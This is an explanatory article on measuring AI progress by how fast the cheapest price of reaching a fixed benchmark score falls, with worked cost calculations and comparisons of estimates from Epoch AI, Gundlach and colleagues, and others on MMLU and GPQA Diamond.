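# The falling cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score as a measure of AI progress

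## Benchmarks, their ceilings and the price of running a model

The cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score is a measure of progress in artificial intelligence. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models. Most accounts of progress follow the best score as it rises from year to year. To measure cost instead, an analyst picks one score and records over time the lowest price at which any model on the market reaches it. If that price was $10 last year and is $1 now, the same performance has become ten times cheaper, whether or not the best score has changed.

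The models discussed here are language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and GPQA Diamond, appear often in the evidence.

### The two tests

MMLU, the older benchmark, comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. In the original set-up, the model reads a question, sometimes after up to five solved examples, and assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D. The most probable letter counts as its answer, and the score is the percentage of answers that match the answer key.

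In 2020 the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, while three smaller versions scored near 25%. People recruited online, without special training, scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, using the results of strong exam candidates where available and educated guesses for the rest.

GPQA Diamond is smaller and much harder. Its parent test, GPQA, consists of 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be "Google-proof". Skilled non-experts scored only 34% after spending more than half an hour per question with open web access, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), and people with or working towards a doctorate in the field scored 65%. Diamond is a selection of 198 of these questions. Expert checkers had answered each one correctly, and no more than one of three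 non-experts had, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard from a company that tests models. Leaderboards often print the 65% next to Diamond's name, as Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* does, but the figure comes from the larger set. It understates how well experts would do on Diamond, which keeps only questions that experts got right. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when the test came out, scored 39% on Diamond.

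Scoring again means counting correct letters, though here the model usually writes out an answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA*, a public implementation of the test, prompts the model to reply with the word "ANSWER" and a letter, and the score is the share of correct replies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that a few older models scored between 13% and 15% on Diamond, worse than chance, because they got no points for questions where they didn't follow the required format.

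Random guessing among four options gives an expected score of 25%, or about 50 of 198 questions, give or take six. The useful part of the scale therefore starts at 25%, and raw scores just above that overstate what a model knows. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this formula, GPT-4's 39% corresponds to knowing about 19% of the answers, and a score of 42% on MMLU to knowing about 23%. The correction is rough because real models can often rule out one or two options.

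### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. MMLU was the first to saturate. By mid-2024 several models scored about 88%, close to the estimated expert score, and the leaders later passed 90%. As of late November 2026, Artificial Analysis lists MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options per question, but not the original MMLU.

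Scores on GPQA Diamond are also near the ceiling. On 19 November 2026, the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard from OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 96.5% and listed 28 models above 90%. Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May.

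Anyone who watched only this test would conclude that progress had nearly stopped. Part of the reason is plain arithmetic. A model that halves its errors from 40% to 20% gains twenty points, and one that halves them from 8% to 4% gains four. Broader measures show no such stop. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models have climbed that scale by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that write long intermediate working before they answer). The trend for models without such working was 6 points a year. The two measures part company at the end of this table:

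| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond (Vals AI) | Capabilities index (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.25% | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73.23% | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.61% | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 95.45% | 154.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 95.20% | 161.1 |

Between the last two rows, the GPQA score falls by a quarter of a point, or half a question, while the index rises by more than six points. Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for the two models' index scores do not overlap, so the difference in the index is probably real. The GPQA difference is noise, since Epoch AI reports a standard error of 2 to 3 points for its own GPQA scores, even with many repeated runs. That error is larger than the gap between most adjacent models at the top of any of these leaderboards.

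The practical ceiling also lies below 100%, because some questions are faulty. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, a hundred from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test contains errors. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions checked. The answer key was wrong for 33%, and other questions were unclear or had more than one right answer. Even a model that knew everything would lose marks on many of the faulty questions, so the highest realistic score is somewhere in the mid-nineties. The faults also change rankings. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came 16th in virology on all the questions but tied for first when Gema and colleagues removed the faulty ones. In law and formal logic, some models did as well or better on faulty questions as on sound ones, possibly because they had memorised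 the answer key in training.

Benchmarks other than MMLU also contain invalid questions. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used odd statistical patterns in models' answers to find such questions across nine widely used benchmarks.

Nobody has a firm error rate for GPQA Diamond. One of the test's creators, writing on a site hosted by NYU, estimated that between 74% and 100% of the questions are sound, and guessed that the true share is near the top of that range. He says that past the ceiling, a rising score increasingly reflects models getting better at predicting the question writers' mistakes. A model that scores 96.5% misses about seven of the 198 questions, and a handful of wrong answer keys could account for most of those misses.

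### Tokens and bills

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word or part of a word. They quote prices per million tokens, nearly always with one rate for input (what the customer sends) and a higher rate for output (what the model writes). In Vals AI's list, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The cost of a run is then

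input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price.

The price per token alone can be misleading because models differ greatly in how many tokens they produce. A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens of working before it answers a multiple-choice question, and the customer pays for all of them.

A model with lower token prices can cost more to run if it generates more tokens. In a hypothetical benchmark of 198 questions, each question is 300 tokens long. Model A costs $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, and generates 500 tokens per answer. Each question therefore costs $0.0006 for input and $0.0040 for output, or $0.0046 in total. Model B is a reasoning model that costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, but generates 10,000 tokens per answer. Each question costs $0.00015 for input and $0.0200 for output, or about $0.0202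 in total. The full benchmark costs $0.91 with Model A and $3.99 with Model B, more than four times as much.

The same reversal occurs with real prices. OpenAI charges $0.40 per million output tokens for GPT-5 Nano, a small reasoning model, which is a quarter of its rate for the older GPT-4.1 Mini. But on GPQA Diamond, Vals AI recorded about 12,450 tokens per question for GPT-5 Nano and 2,250 for GPT-4.1 Mini. If every token is charged at the output rate, GPT-5 Nano costs 0.50 cents per question and GPT-4.1 Mini costs 0.36 cents. GPT-5 Nano also scored lower, at 63% compared with 68%.

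### The score curve

A model's score depends on how much the user spends, because the user can let the model reason for longer or try several times. A review of capability metrics by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, treats the score as a function of expenditure, *s*(*x*), where *x* may stand for money, tokens or time. The score typically rises with expenditure and then levels off, but it can take a very large expenditure to reach that point. METR cites AlphaCode, a programming system whose accuracy went from near zero on a single try to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million.

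One of two ways to read such a graph is to fix the spending and read off the score. Most published results take this form, often without stating the budget. Once a benchmark is saturated, all good models score near the maximum and this reading no longer distinguishes them, so evaluators sometimes keep the budget low on purpose to separate their scores. METR mentions an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that the institute could not compute its usual measure.

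One can also fix the score, say at 80%, and use the curve to find the least spending that reaches it. In METR's notation this amount is *s*⁻¹(*s̄*), where *s̄* is the chosen score. It is finite only if the model can reach *s̄*. The subject here is this second reading, taken over all the models on sale at a given date.

OpenRouter's figures from November 2026 show roughly what the graph looks like for a whole market. Each point is one model, plotted by its GPQA Diamond score and its average cost per question. A score of 84.8% is available for $0.001 per question, 91.1% for about $0.01, 94.4% for $0.02, and the top score of 96.5% for $0.095. Many models cost far more than others with similar scores. One that scores 87.4% costs $0.003 per question, while another that scores 86.7% costs $0.75, about 250 times as much. An average over models would mostly reflect the overpriced ones, so the measure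 follows the cheapest model that reaches the score.

### "LLMflation"

*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024) was the first popular statement of the idea. It was posted on 12 November 2024 on the website of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. "LLM" stands for large language model. Appenzeller collected MMLU scores from model makers and outside evaluators, recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive, and averaged input and output prices where they differed. He then looked for the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42.

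When GPT-3 opened to the public in November 2021, it was the only model that qualified, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later the cheapest was Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta that the hosting company Together.ai sold for $0.06. The price had fallen a thousandfold, or tenfold a year. GPT-4 was the first model to reach a score of 83, in March 2023, and the price of that score had since fallen by a factor of about 62 in twenty months, or roughly twelvefold a year. Appenzeller compared the trend with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and judged the price decline faster than the fall in computing costs during the PC revolution.

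He acknowledged that developers may have trained models on MMLU questions, by accident or on purpose, and that the published scores did not all come from the same test conditions. He also acknowledged that he may have missed a cheaper model, because he searched only those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The low threshold is another reason for some caution, since a model can score 42 by knowing less than a quarter of the answers and guessing the rest.

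His prices were also per token, and he did not adjust for how much each model writes. This made little difference in his data, which excluded results where models reasoned step by step before answering. But the first reasoning models were two months old when the post appeared, and OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, the same as GPT-3's price at launch.

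## What the cost of a fixed score is, and how it is computed

For a single model, the cost of a fixed score is the least that a user must spend for the model to reach it. Let *s*ₘ(*x*) be the score of model *m* at spending *x*, and let *s̄* be the threshold, the score that stays fixed. The cost is then

*x*ₘ(*s̄*) = inf { *x* : *s*ₘ(*x*) ≥ *s̄* },

where "inf" (infimum) means the lower edge of the range of budgets that are large enough. This is the *s*⁻¹(*s̄*) of *Metrics of Agent Ability*, the review that Tom Cunningham wrote for METR in July 2026. If the model never reaches the threshold, the cost is infinite.

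For the market as a whole, the fixed-score cost at date *t* is the minimum over *M*ₜ, the set of models on sale that day at that day's prices:

*C*ₜ(*s̄*) = min { *x*ₘ(*s̄*) : *m* in *M*ₜ }.

This price is also infinite until some model reaches the threshold. No model reached 83 on MMLU at any price before GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Many price series therefore start with a model that had just set a record, and such models tend to be expensive.

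From then on, the cost falls whenever a cheaper model reaches the score. It can also rise if a seller raises a price or withdraws the cheapest model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that some prices rose, generally because cheap hosting companies had stopped offering old models. They excluded those increases as unrelated to progress.

To compare periods of different lengths, analysts convert a fall in cost into an annual reduction factor. If the cost is *C*₀ at the start and *C*₁ after *T* years, the factor is (*C*₀/*C*₁)^(1/*T*). For example, a fall from $8 to $1 in eighteen months gives a factor of 8^(1/1.5), or 4x a year.

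Nobody observes the full curve for every model. An evaluator usually runs a model once at its default settings, which gives a single point. The estimated cost of reaching a score is the cheapest observed point at or above that score, which is an upper bound on the true cost. For example, a model that scores 90% for a dollar might have scored 80% for ten cents with less reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues captured a little more of the curve for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 by treating its different reasoning levels as separate models.

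In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) call the cost of reaching a fixed score the "price of thought" and report it per question. They estimate that scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question with an o3 model that OpenAI released in January 2025. Their article is based on a longer study, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026).

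Three other measures are easy to confuse with this one. The simplest is the score at a fixed level of spending, which is the other way to read a curve of score against spending.

If each new generation of models made every score cheaper by the same factor, the two readings would carry the same information, and any threshold would give the same rate of decline. METR doubts that progress works this way, because new models also reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. A rate of decline therefore means little without the threshold used to measure it.

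### Token price and run cost

The second related measure is the token price at a fixed score, which is the price per million tokens of the cheapest model that reaches that score. Appenzeller's estimates used this measure. Run cost, which is the cost of the whole test or of an average question, also depends on the number of tokens used. The annual fall in run cost is roughly the annual fall in token price divided by the annual growth in tokens per question. If token prices fall tenfold while the cheapest qualifying models come to use four times as many tokens, run cost falls only 2.5-fold.

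The choice of measure can change which model counts as the cheapest. At a threshold of 60% on GPQA Diamond, GPT-5 Nano has a lower token price than GPT-4.1 Mini but a higher run cost.

Run cost better measures what a buyer pays for a score, but token prices are easier to find because companies publish them and web archives keep old price lists. Calculating run cost also requires token counts, which exist only where someone ran the test and recorded them.

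The choice between token price and run cost matters more in some periods than in others. In March 2025, Ben Cottier and three colleagues at Epoch AI published an analysis based on token prices and checked six of their trends against the cost of running the tests. The two measures had fallen at similar rates. The largest gap was for matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond, where token price fell 400x a year and run cost fell 200x. Most models in the period they checked gave short answers.

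Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much wider gap in 2025 and 2026. Adjusted for model quality, the price per token roughly halved each year, but the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. Token prices alone are therefore no longer a reliable guide to what buyers pay. The cost of reaching a particular score may still have fallen, because Zhu's index tracks prices across the market, while the fixed-score cost tracks only the cheapest model that reaches the score.

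### Cost-of-pass

The third relative comes from Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*. They define the cost-of-pass of model *m* on problem *p* as

*v*(*m*, *p*) = *C*ₘ(*p*) / *R*ₘ(*p*),

where *C* is the expected cost of one attempt and *R* is the probability that an attempt succeeds. The result is the expected cost of getting one correct answer by trying until one arrives. The first attempt always costs *C*. A second is necessary only if the first fails, which has probability 1 − *R*, a third only if both fail, and so on. The total is *C* × (1 + (1 − *R*) + (1 − *R*)² + …), which equals *C*/*R*.

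Erol and colleagues ran ten models on up to 128 questions from each of several tests, eight times per question. On GPQA Diamond, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cost $0.00096 per attempt and answered correctly 46.5% of the time. If every question were equally hard for the model, it would need about 2.15 attempts (1/0.465) per correct answer, so its cost-of-pass would be about $0.0021.

The sum is valid only if retries are independent, so that each attempt has the same chance of success. That is reasonable for repeated random attempts at one question with a known *R*, but not when someone applies the average *R* to a whole test. Suppose that Llama 3.3 70B always got the same 46.5% of questions right and the others wrong. The formula would still give $0.0021, but each question the model got right would cost $0.00096, and retrying the others would never produce a correct answer.

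Erol and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the ratio for each question before averaging. A question that a model never answers correctly then has an infinite cost, so they add a human expert as a fallback. For GPQA Diamond, they estimate that the expert costs $58 per question, based on 35 minutes of work at $100 an hour. With OpenAI's o1 and the expert as the only options, the average cost was $8.07 per question. Nearly all of that was the expert's fee for answering roughly one question in seven.

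The formula also assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer and stop. Checking is free on a benchmark, which has an answer key, but a user with a real chemistry problem may have to pay for it. If an expert at $100 an hour took one minute to check each attempt, 2.15 checks would cost about $3.60, roughly 1,700 times the cost of the model's attempts. Erol and colleagues leave verification out of their main results, although their framework can include it.

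Random guessing can make cost-of-pass misleadingly low. A model that picks one of four letters at random has *R* = 1/4 on every question, so its cost-of-pass is only four times the cost of a guess. When Erol and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B reply with a random letter, its cost-of-pass on GPQA Diamond was $0.00021, far below that of any serious model. It never needed the expert, because every question has some chance of a lucky guess. But the guesses are worthless to anyone who can't tell which of them are right. Erol and colleagues recommend excluding random guessers or requiring several correct answers in a row.

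A fixed score threshold excludes models that only guess from the start. The table below gives a rough cost-of-pass for GPQA Diamond, without the human fallback, calculated by dividing average cost by average score, both as reported by Erol and colleagues.

| Model | Cost per attempt | Score | Cost ÷ score | Reaches 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.00018 | 17.9% | $0.0010 | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $0.00096 | 46.5% | $0.0021 | No |
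| o3-mini | about $0.01 | 71.7% | about $0.014 | Yes |
| o1 | $0.25 | 73.8% | $0.34 | Yes |

Llama 3.1 8B has the best ratio of score to price, even though it scores below chance. A threshold of 70% excludes it regardless of its price, and the fixed-score cost is o3-mini's one cent. The ratio lets a low price make up for a low score, which makes sense when retries are cheap and errors are easy to spot.

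To find the lowest cost across the whole market, Erol and colleagues take the cheapest option separately for each question, as if a buyer knew in advance which model would solve it. The fixed-score cost instead uses one model for the whole test.

### Epoch AI's procedure

Cottier and colleagues turned the definition into a procedure that anyone can repeat from public data. It has six steps.

1. Give each model a single price, the average of its input and output prices with a weight of three on input. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at $3 for input and $15 for output, gets (3 × 3 + 15)/4 = $6 per million tokens. A later price change counts as a new entry with a new date.
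2. Exclude reasoning models, because their long outputs make prices per token misleading.
3. Choose the thresholds. Whenever a model beats all earlier scores on a benchmark, its score becomes one.
4. Go through the models at or above the threshold in order of release, and keep each one that is cheaper than all the qualifying models before it.
5. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of price against release date. The slope gives the annual reduction factor.
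6. Report the result only if the line rests on at least four models.

Step 1 departs from the definition in two ways. If a developer sells its own model, Cottier and colleagues use the developer's price. For open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, which many companies host, they use the median price across hosts, although a buyer could choose the cheapest.

The weighting also fits these tests poorly. It assumes three input tokens for every output token, but a GPQA question is a few hundred tokens long and the answer is often longer. This mismatch can affect the trend because answer length and the ratio of output price to input price both vary between models. In the price list that Erol and colleagues used, output costs five times as much as input for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the same as input for Llama 3.3 70B.

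Step 5 uses a logarithm on the assumption that prices fall by a constant percentage each year rather than a constant number of dollars. Cottier and colleagues tried both versions and found that the logarithmic one fitted much better by a standard criterion for comparing statistical models.

### GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond

The best-known result of this procedure is that the price of GPT-4's performance on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 40 per year. The threshold is 33%, the score of the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Epoch AI had no direct result for the original March 2023 version, so Cottier and colleagues gave it the June version's score because the two had performed similarly on other tests. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, but evaluators differ in their prompts and scoring. With the correction for guessing, 33% corresponds to knowing about 11% of the answers.

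Six models survive step 4:

| Model | Date | Score | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| Mistral Large | 26 February 2024 | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4 March 2024 | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 May 2024 | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
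| Phi 4 | 13 December 2024 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

The price fell by a factor of 312.5 from the first model to the last, over about 1.75 years. The annual factor is 312.5^(1/1.75), or between 26 and 27. The fitted line falls from $53.03 to $0.08 over the same period, a factor of about 663. Its annual factor is 663^(1/1.75), or about 41, which Epoch AI rounds to 40.

The two results differ because the fitted line misses both ends of the series. It starts 41% above GPT-4's actual price and ends a third below Phi 4's. The price fell about sixfold in the first eleven months, from $37.50 to $6, then 46-fold in the next 74 days, to $0.13, and hardly moved for the remaining seven months. The sharp drop in the middle makes the best-fit straight line steeper, which raises its start and lowers its end.

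The figure of 26 measures the change in price between two dates. The figure of 41 estimates a steady underlying rate, so it is reliable only if there was one. Both are sensitive to where the series ends. If it had ended with Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2024, the endpoints would have given 133x a year. The data run to at least 5 February 2025, and no cheaper qualifying model had appeared by then, so counting up to that day gives 21x a year. The procedure misses this kind of pause because it keeps only the dates on which the price fell to a new low.

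The slope is also uncertain because it is fitted to only six points. The textbook formula gives a 90% confidence interval of roughly 4.5x to 400x a year, and even that assumes the points are independent, which they are not, since each has to be cheaper than the last. Small errors in the scores can also change which models qualify. Claude 3 Haiku scores exactly at the threshold, and the standard error of Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond scores is about three percentage points. At a threshold of 39%, both Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral Large would drop out.

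### A regression on score and date

Gundlach and colleagues estimate the decline by fitting a single regression to models with many different scores, rather than following one threshold at a time. The regression separates the effect of the score on cost from the effect of time.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of one benchmark run for each model from token counts published by Epoch AI. These counts are often totals over eight to sixteen runs, so the researchers divided them by the number of runs. They then multiplied the result by the lowest token price on the market, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025 taken from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website. For GPQA Diamond, this gave 138 data points from 93 models, including reasoning models.

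The regression is

log(run cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × *t* + error,

where *t* is the date in years. The logit of a score *Y*, written as a fraction, is ln(*Y*/(1 − *Y*)), the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 75% has 1.10, 90% has 2.20 and 99% has 4.60. Near the top of the scale, small gains in score are large gains in logit: going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, while going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20.

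Gundlach and colleagues give two reasons for using the logit transformation. First, scores can't go below 0 or above 1, but a straight line fitted to raw scores eventually would. Second, earlier research found that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as computing power grows by equal multiples, and the logit turns that curve into a straight line. However, the transformation doesn't adjust for guessing. On a four-option test, random guessing gives an expected score of 25%, which is a logit of −1.10, and a rise from 25% to 33% counts for about as much as a rise from 50% to 60%.

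The coefficient β₁ measures how much more a higher score costs at a given date. If it were 1, cost would be proportional to the odds, and a score of 75% (odds of three to one) would cost three times as much as a score of 50%. The coefficient of interest, β₂, measures how the logarithm of cost changes per year at a fixed score. With natural logarithms, cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. A β₂ of −1.67 means that the cost falls by a factor of 5.3 each year, the result Gundlach and colleagues obtained for GPQA Diamond.

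That result comes from a regression on the price-performance frontier, which includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. A regression on all models would describe the typical model on sale, and many models cost far more than the cheapest one at their score. The fitted line still runs through the middle of the frontier models, so it only approximates the minimum cost.

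Pooling bases the estimate on many more than six data points, but it gives a single rate of decline averaged across all scores. When Gundlach and colleagues instead sorted models into bands by score and fitted each band separately, the cost of high scores fell much faster than the cost of low ones.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than Epoch AI's: they use run cost instead of token price, they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and they study a later period. The period can matter a lot. In the GPQA Diamond series, the price at the 33% threshold fell 312-fold in total, but it had already fallen 75-fold by March 2024, the month before Gundlach and colleagues' data begin. It fell only about fourfold after that.

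## How fast the cost has fallen

The newest estimate is that the cost falls by about 47% per quarter, or a factor of 13 per year. It comes from *The plunging price of thought*, by Roodman and Luke Emberson, which Epoch AI published on 22 September 2026. The data begin in 2023 and cover five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Roodman and Bye calculate that a $50,000 car getting cheaper at that pace would sell for $296 two years later.

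Roodman and Emberson use more of each model's score curve than earlier studies, which mostly had one point per model. Huxiu's Chinese article *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* ("When thinking starts to get as cheap as electricity", 2026) describes how they plot each model's score against its budget, overlay the curves of many models, and find the lowest cost at which any curve reaches the chosen score. The lowest cost for a modest score can then come from a strong model that reasons only briefly.

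The 47% is a central value, and the estimate varies with the choice of models and statistics. The cost fell by 39% to 43% per quarter (7x to 10x a year) on game benchmarks and by 50% to 52% (16x to 19x) on mathematics benchmarks. Roodman and Bye consider the results reasonably representative but warn against treating them as exact. They think coarser evidence suggests that the cost has fallen at a similar rate since November 2021, when GPT-3 opened to the public.

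A steady quarterly rate also hides long pauses and sudden drops. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the cost changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then fell sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026). A buyer who applied the average rate to FrontierMath at the start of 2026 would have underestimated the cost for months.

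### The 725-fold example

The study's best-known example is the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, it was about $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched the score for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less. The cost fell by a factor of roughly 81 per year, six times the study's average rate.

It is not certain which model set the starting price. Roodman and Bye name o3 and date its release to 31 January 2025. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, and TechSpot repeat the name. But OpenAI released the smaller, cheaper o3-mini that day and the full o3 in April. The date therefore suggests o3-mini, but the price looks high for that model, which cost about one cent per question and scored 71.7% when Erol and colleagues ran it on GPQA Diamond.

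The threshold may explain part of the difference. TechSpot gives the threshold of the study's main GPQA series as 81.25%, which is exactly the expected score of a model that knows 75% of the answers and guesses the rest. The 75% in the example may therefore be a score corrected for guessing. If so, the raw score is almost ten points above the score Erol and colleagues measured, and o3-mini would have needed far more reasoning to reach it. If 75% is the raw score, a starting price much closer to one cent is plausible. A fall from one cent would be 25-fold, or about 8.5x a year. The rate depends too heavily on the starting price for the example to be strong evidence.

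### Converting between rates

Researchers report the same kind of fall as a quarterly percentage, an annual factor or a halving time. If the cost falls by a share *q* each quarter, a year leaves (1 − *q*)⁴ of it, so the annual reduction factor is

*F* = 1 / (1 − *q*)⁴.

For a quarterly fall of 47%, 0.53⁴ is 0.079, and *F* is 12.7, which rounds to 13. If the cost instead halves every *H* months, it halves 12/*H* times a year. Then

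*F* = 2^(12/*H*), and *H* = 12 × ln 2 / ln *F*.

A cost that falls by a factor of 12.7 a year halves every 3.3 months. Economists often use log points, where a fall of *g* log points a year means *F* = e^*g*. Zhu reports a fall of 0.73 log points a year for a quality-adjusted index of the whole market, which is a factor of only 2.1.

Small differences in the quarterly rate of decline compound into large differences in the annual factor. A cost that falls 45% each quarter falls by a factor of 11 over a year. At 49% the factor is 15, and at 66% it is 75. Two studies that report quite different annual factors may therefore disagree less than it seems.

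### Slower and faster estimates

Gundlach and colleagues found slower declines between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 a year on OTIS Mock AIME (5.3 to 25.9), a set of practice problems modelled on an American school mathematics competition. They also studied SWE-bench Verified, on which models repair reported faults in real software.

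For SWE-bench Verified, the estimated fall in price is 4.7x per year, but the estimate is based on 13 observations and the interval runs from 0.68x to 32x. A factor below 1 means the price rose. At 0.68x, the cost of repairing software at a fixed success rate would have gone up by almost half each year. The data cannot rule that out, so they are weak evidence on whether this kind of work has become cheaper.

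All three figures are for the price-performance frontier. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the factors fell to 3.8x for GPQA Diamond, 7.0x for AIME and 1.6x for SWE-bench Verified. They suspect that developers of the other models had other aims, such as speed or skills these benchmarks do not test.

For comparison, Gundlach and colleagues cite Erol and colleagues' cost-of-pass estimates, which fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH-500, a mathematics test, and 3.2 a year on AIME 2024. The fall on AIME was probably slower partly because the framework includes a human expert's fee. That fee stays in the average as long as no model can solve a question, however cheap the models become.

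Estimates based on token prices show much faster declines. Cottier and colleagues fitted trends for 21 score thresholds on six benchmarks, using prices from November 2021 to February 2025. The price of reaching a given threshold fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50.

The top of that range comes from GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond, for which the token price fell 62-fold in seven months, from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December. The 900x figure extrapolates that fall to a full year, and the price of this score never actually fell 900-fold. Scores at the bottom of the range, 9x a year, include GPT-3.5 Turbo's on HumanEval, a coding test, for which the price fell from $3.25 to $0.12 over 18 months.

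The fitted prices that Cottier and colleagues published make it possible to recover the rate for each of their GPQA thresholds:

| GPQA Diamond threshold | First model to reach it | Length of series | Fall in token price | Fitted annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | GPT-4 | 21 months | 312-fold | 41x |
| 50% | GPT-4 Turbo | 13 months | 125-fold | 46x |
| 53% | GPT-4o | 7 months | 62-fold | about 860x |
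| 56% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.5 months | 33-fold | about 250x |

Moving the threshold from 50% to 53% multiplies the rate by almost nineteen, although three points is about the standard error of a single score. The 50% series starts six months earlier, in a period when the price fell slowly, and both series end with the same model, Phi 4. (For the 56% threshold, Cottier and colleagues give 400x in their separate comparison with run costs.)

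The 21 trends are also not independent. They draw on only 36 distinct prices, and the $0.12 price of Microsoft's Phi 4 is the last point in nine of the trends, so doubling that price would have changed all nine rates.

Results on coding tasks suggest a similar pace. On WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems and have five rounds to improve each one, the lowest cost of reaching a given accuracy has halved roughly every two months, or fallen about 64x a year. That estimate covers accuracy thresholds from 5% to 85% in five-point steps. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, put the cost of a given level of performance at about a thirtieth of what it had been a year earlier, based on Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task.

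In common units, the estimates look like this:

| Estimate | Measure | Annual factor | Fall per quarter | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman, five benchmarks | Run cost | 13x | 47% | 3.3 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | Run cost | 5.3x | 34% | 5.0 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, AIME | Run cost | 11.7x | 46% | 3.4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Run cost | 4.7x | 32% | 5.4 months |
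| Cottier and colleagues, median | Token price | 50x | 62% | 2.1 months |
| WeirdML | Run cost | 64x | 65% | 2 months |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task | 30x | 57% | 2.4 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

The widest gap is between Cottier and colleagues' median of 50x and Gundlach and colleagues' 5.3x on GPQA Diamond. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for the difference (run cost, a later period and more models), but these do not seem enough to explain a tenfold gap.

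Measuring by run cost gives a lower rate, especially when the data include reasoning models. But in Cottier and colleagues' check, the two measures differed by at most a factor of two. Roodman and Emberson also use run cost and include reasoning models, and their average is still 13x.

When Cottier and colleagues dropped all prices from before January 2024, their median decline rose from 50x to 200x a year. This contradicts the argument that prices may fall unusually fast in the first years of a technology, before Gundlach and colleagues' data begin. Those data start only three months after the January 2024 cut-off, so by this evidence prices should have fallen faster in that period, at least until early 2025.

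Cottier and colleagues' minimum of four models per trend could raise their estimates of how fast prices fell. It excludes any score whose price stalled after one or two cuts, so the published rates lean towards scores whose prices kept falling. Having fewer models also makes an estimate noisier, but does not by itself make it higher.

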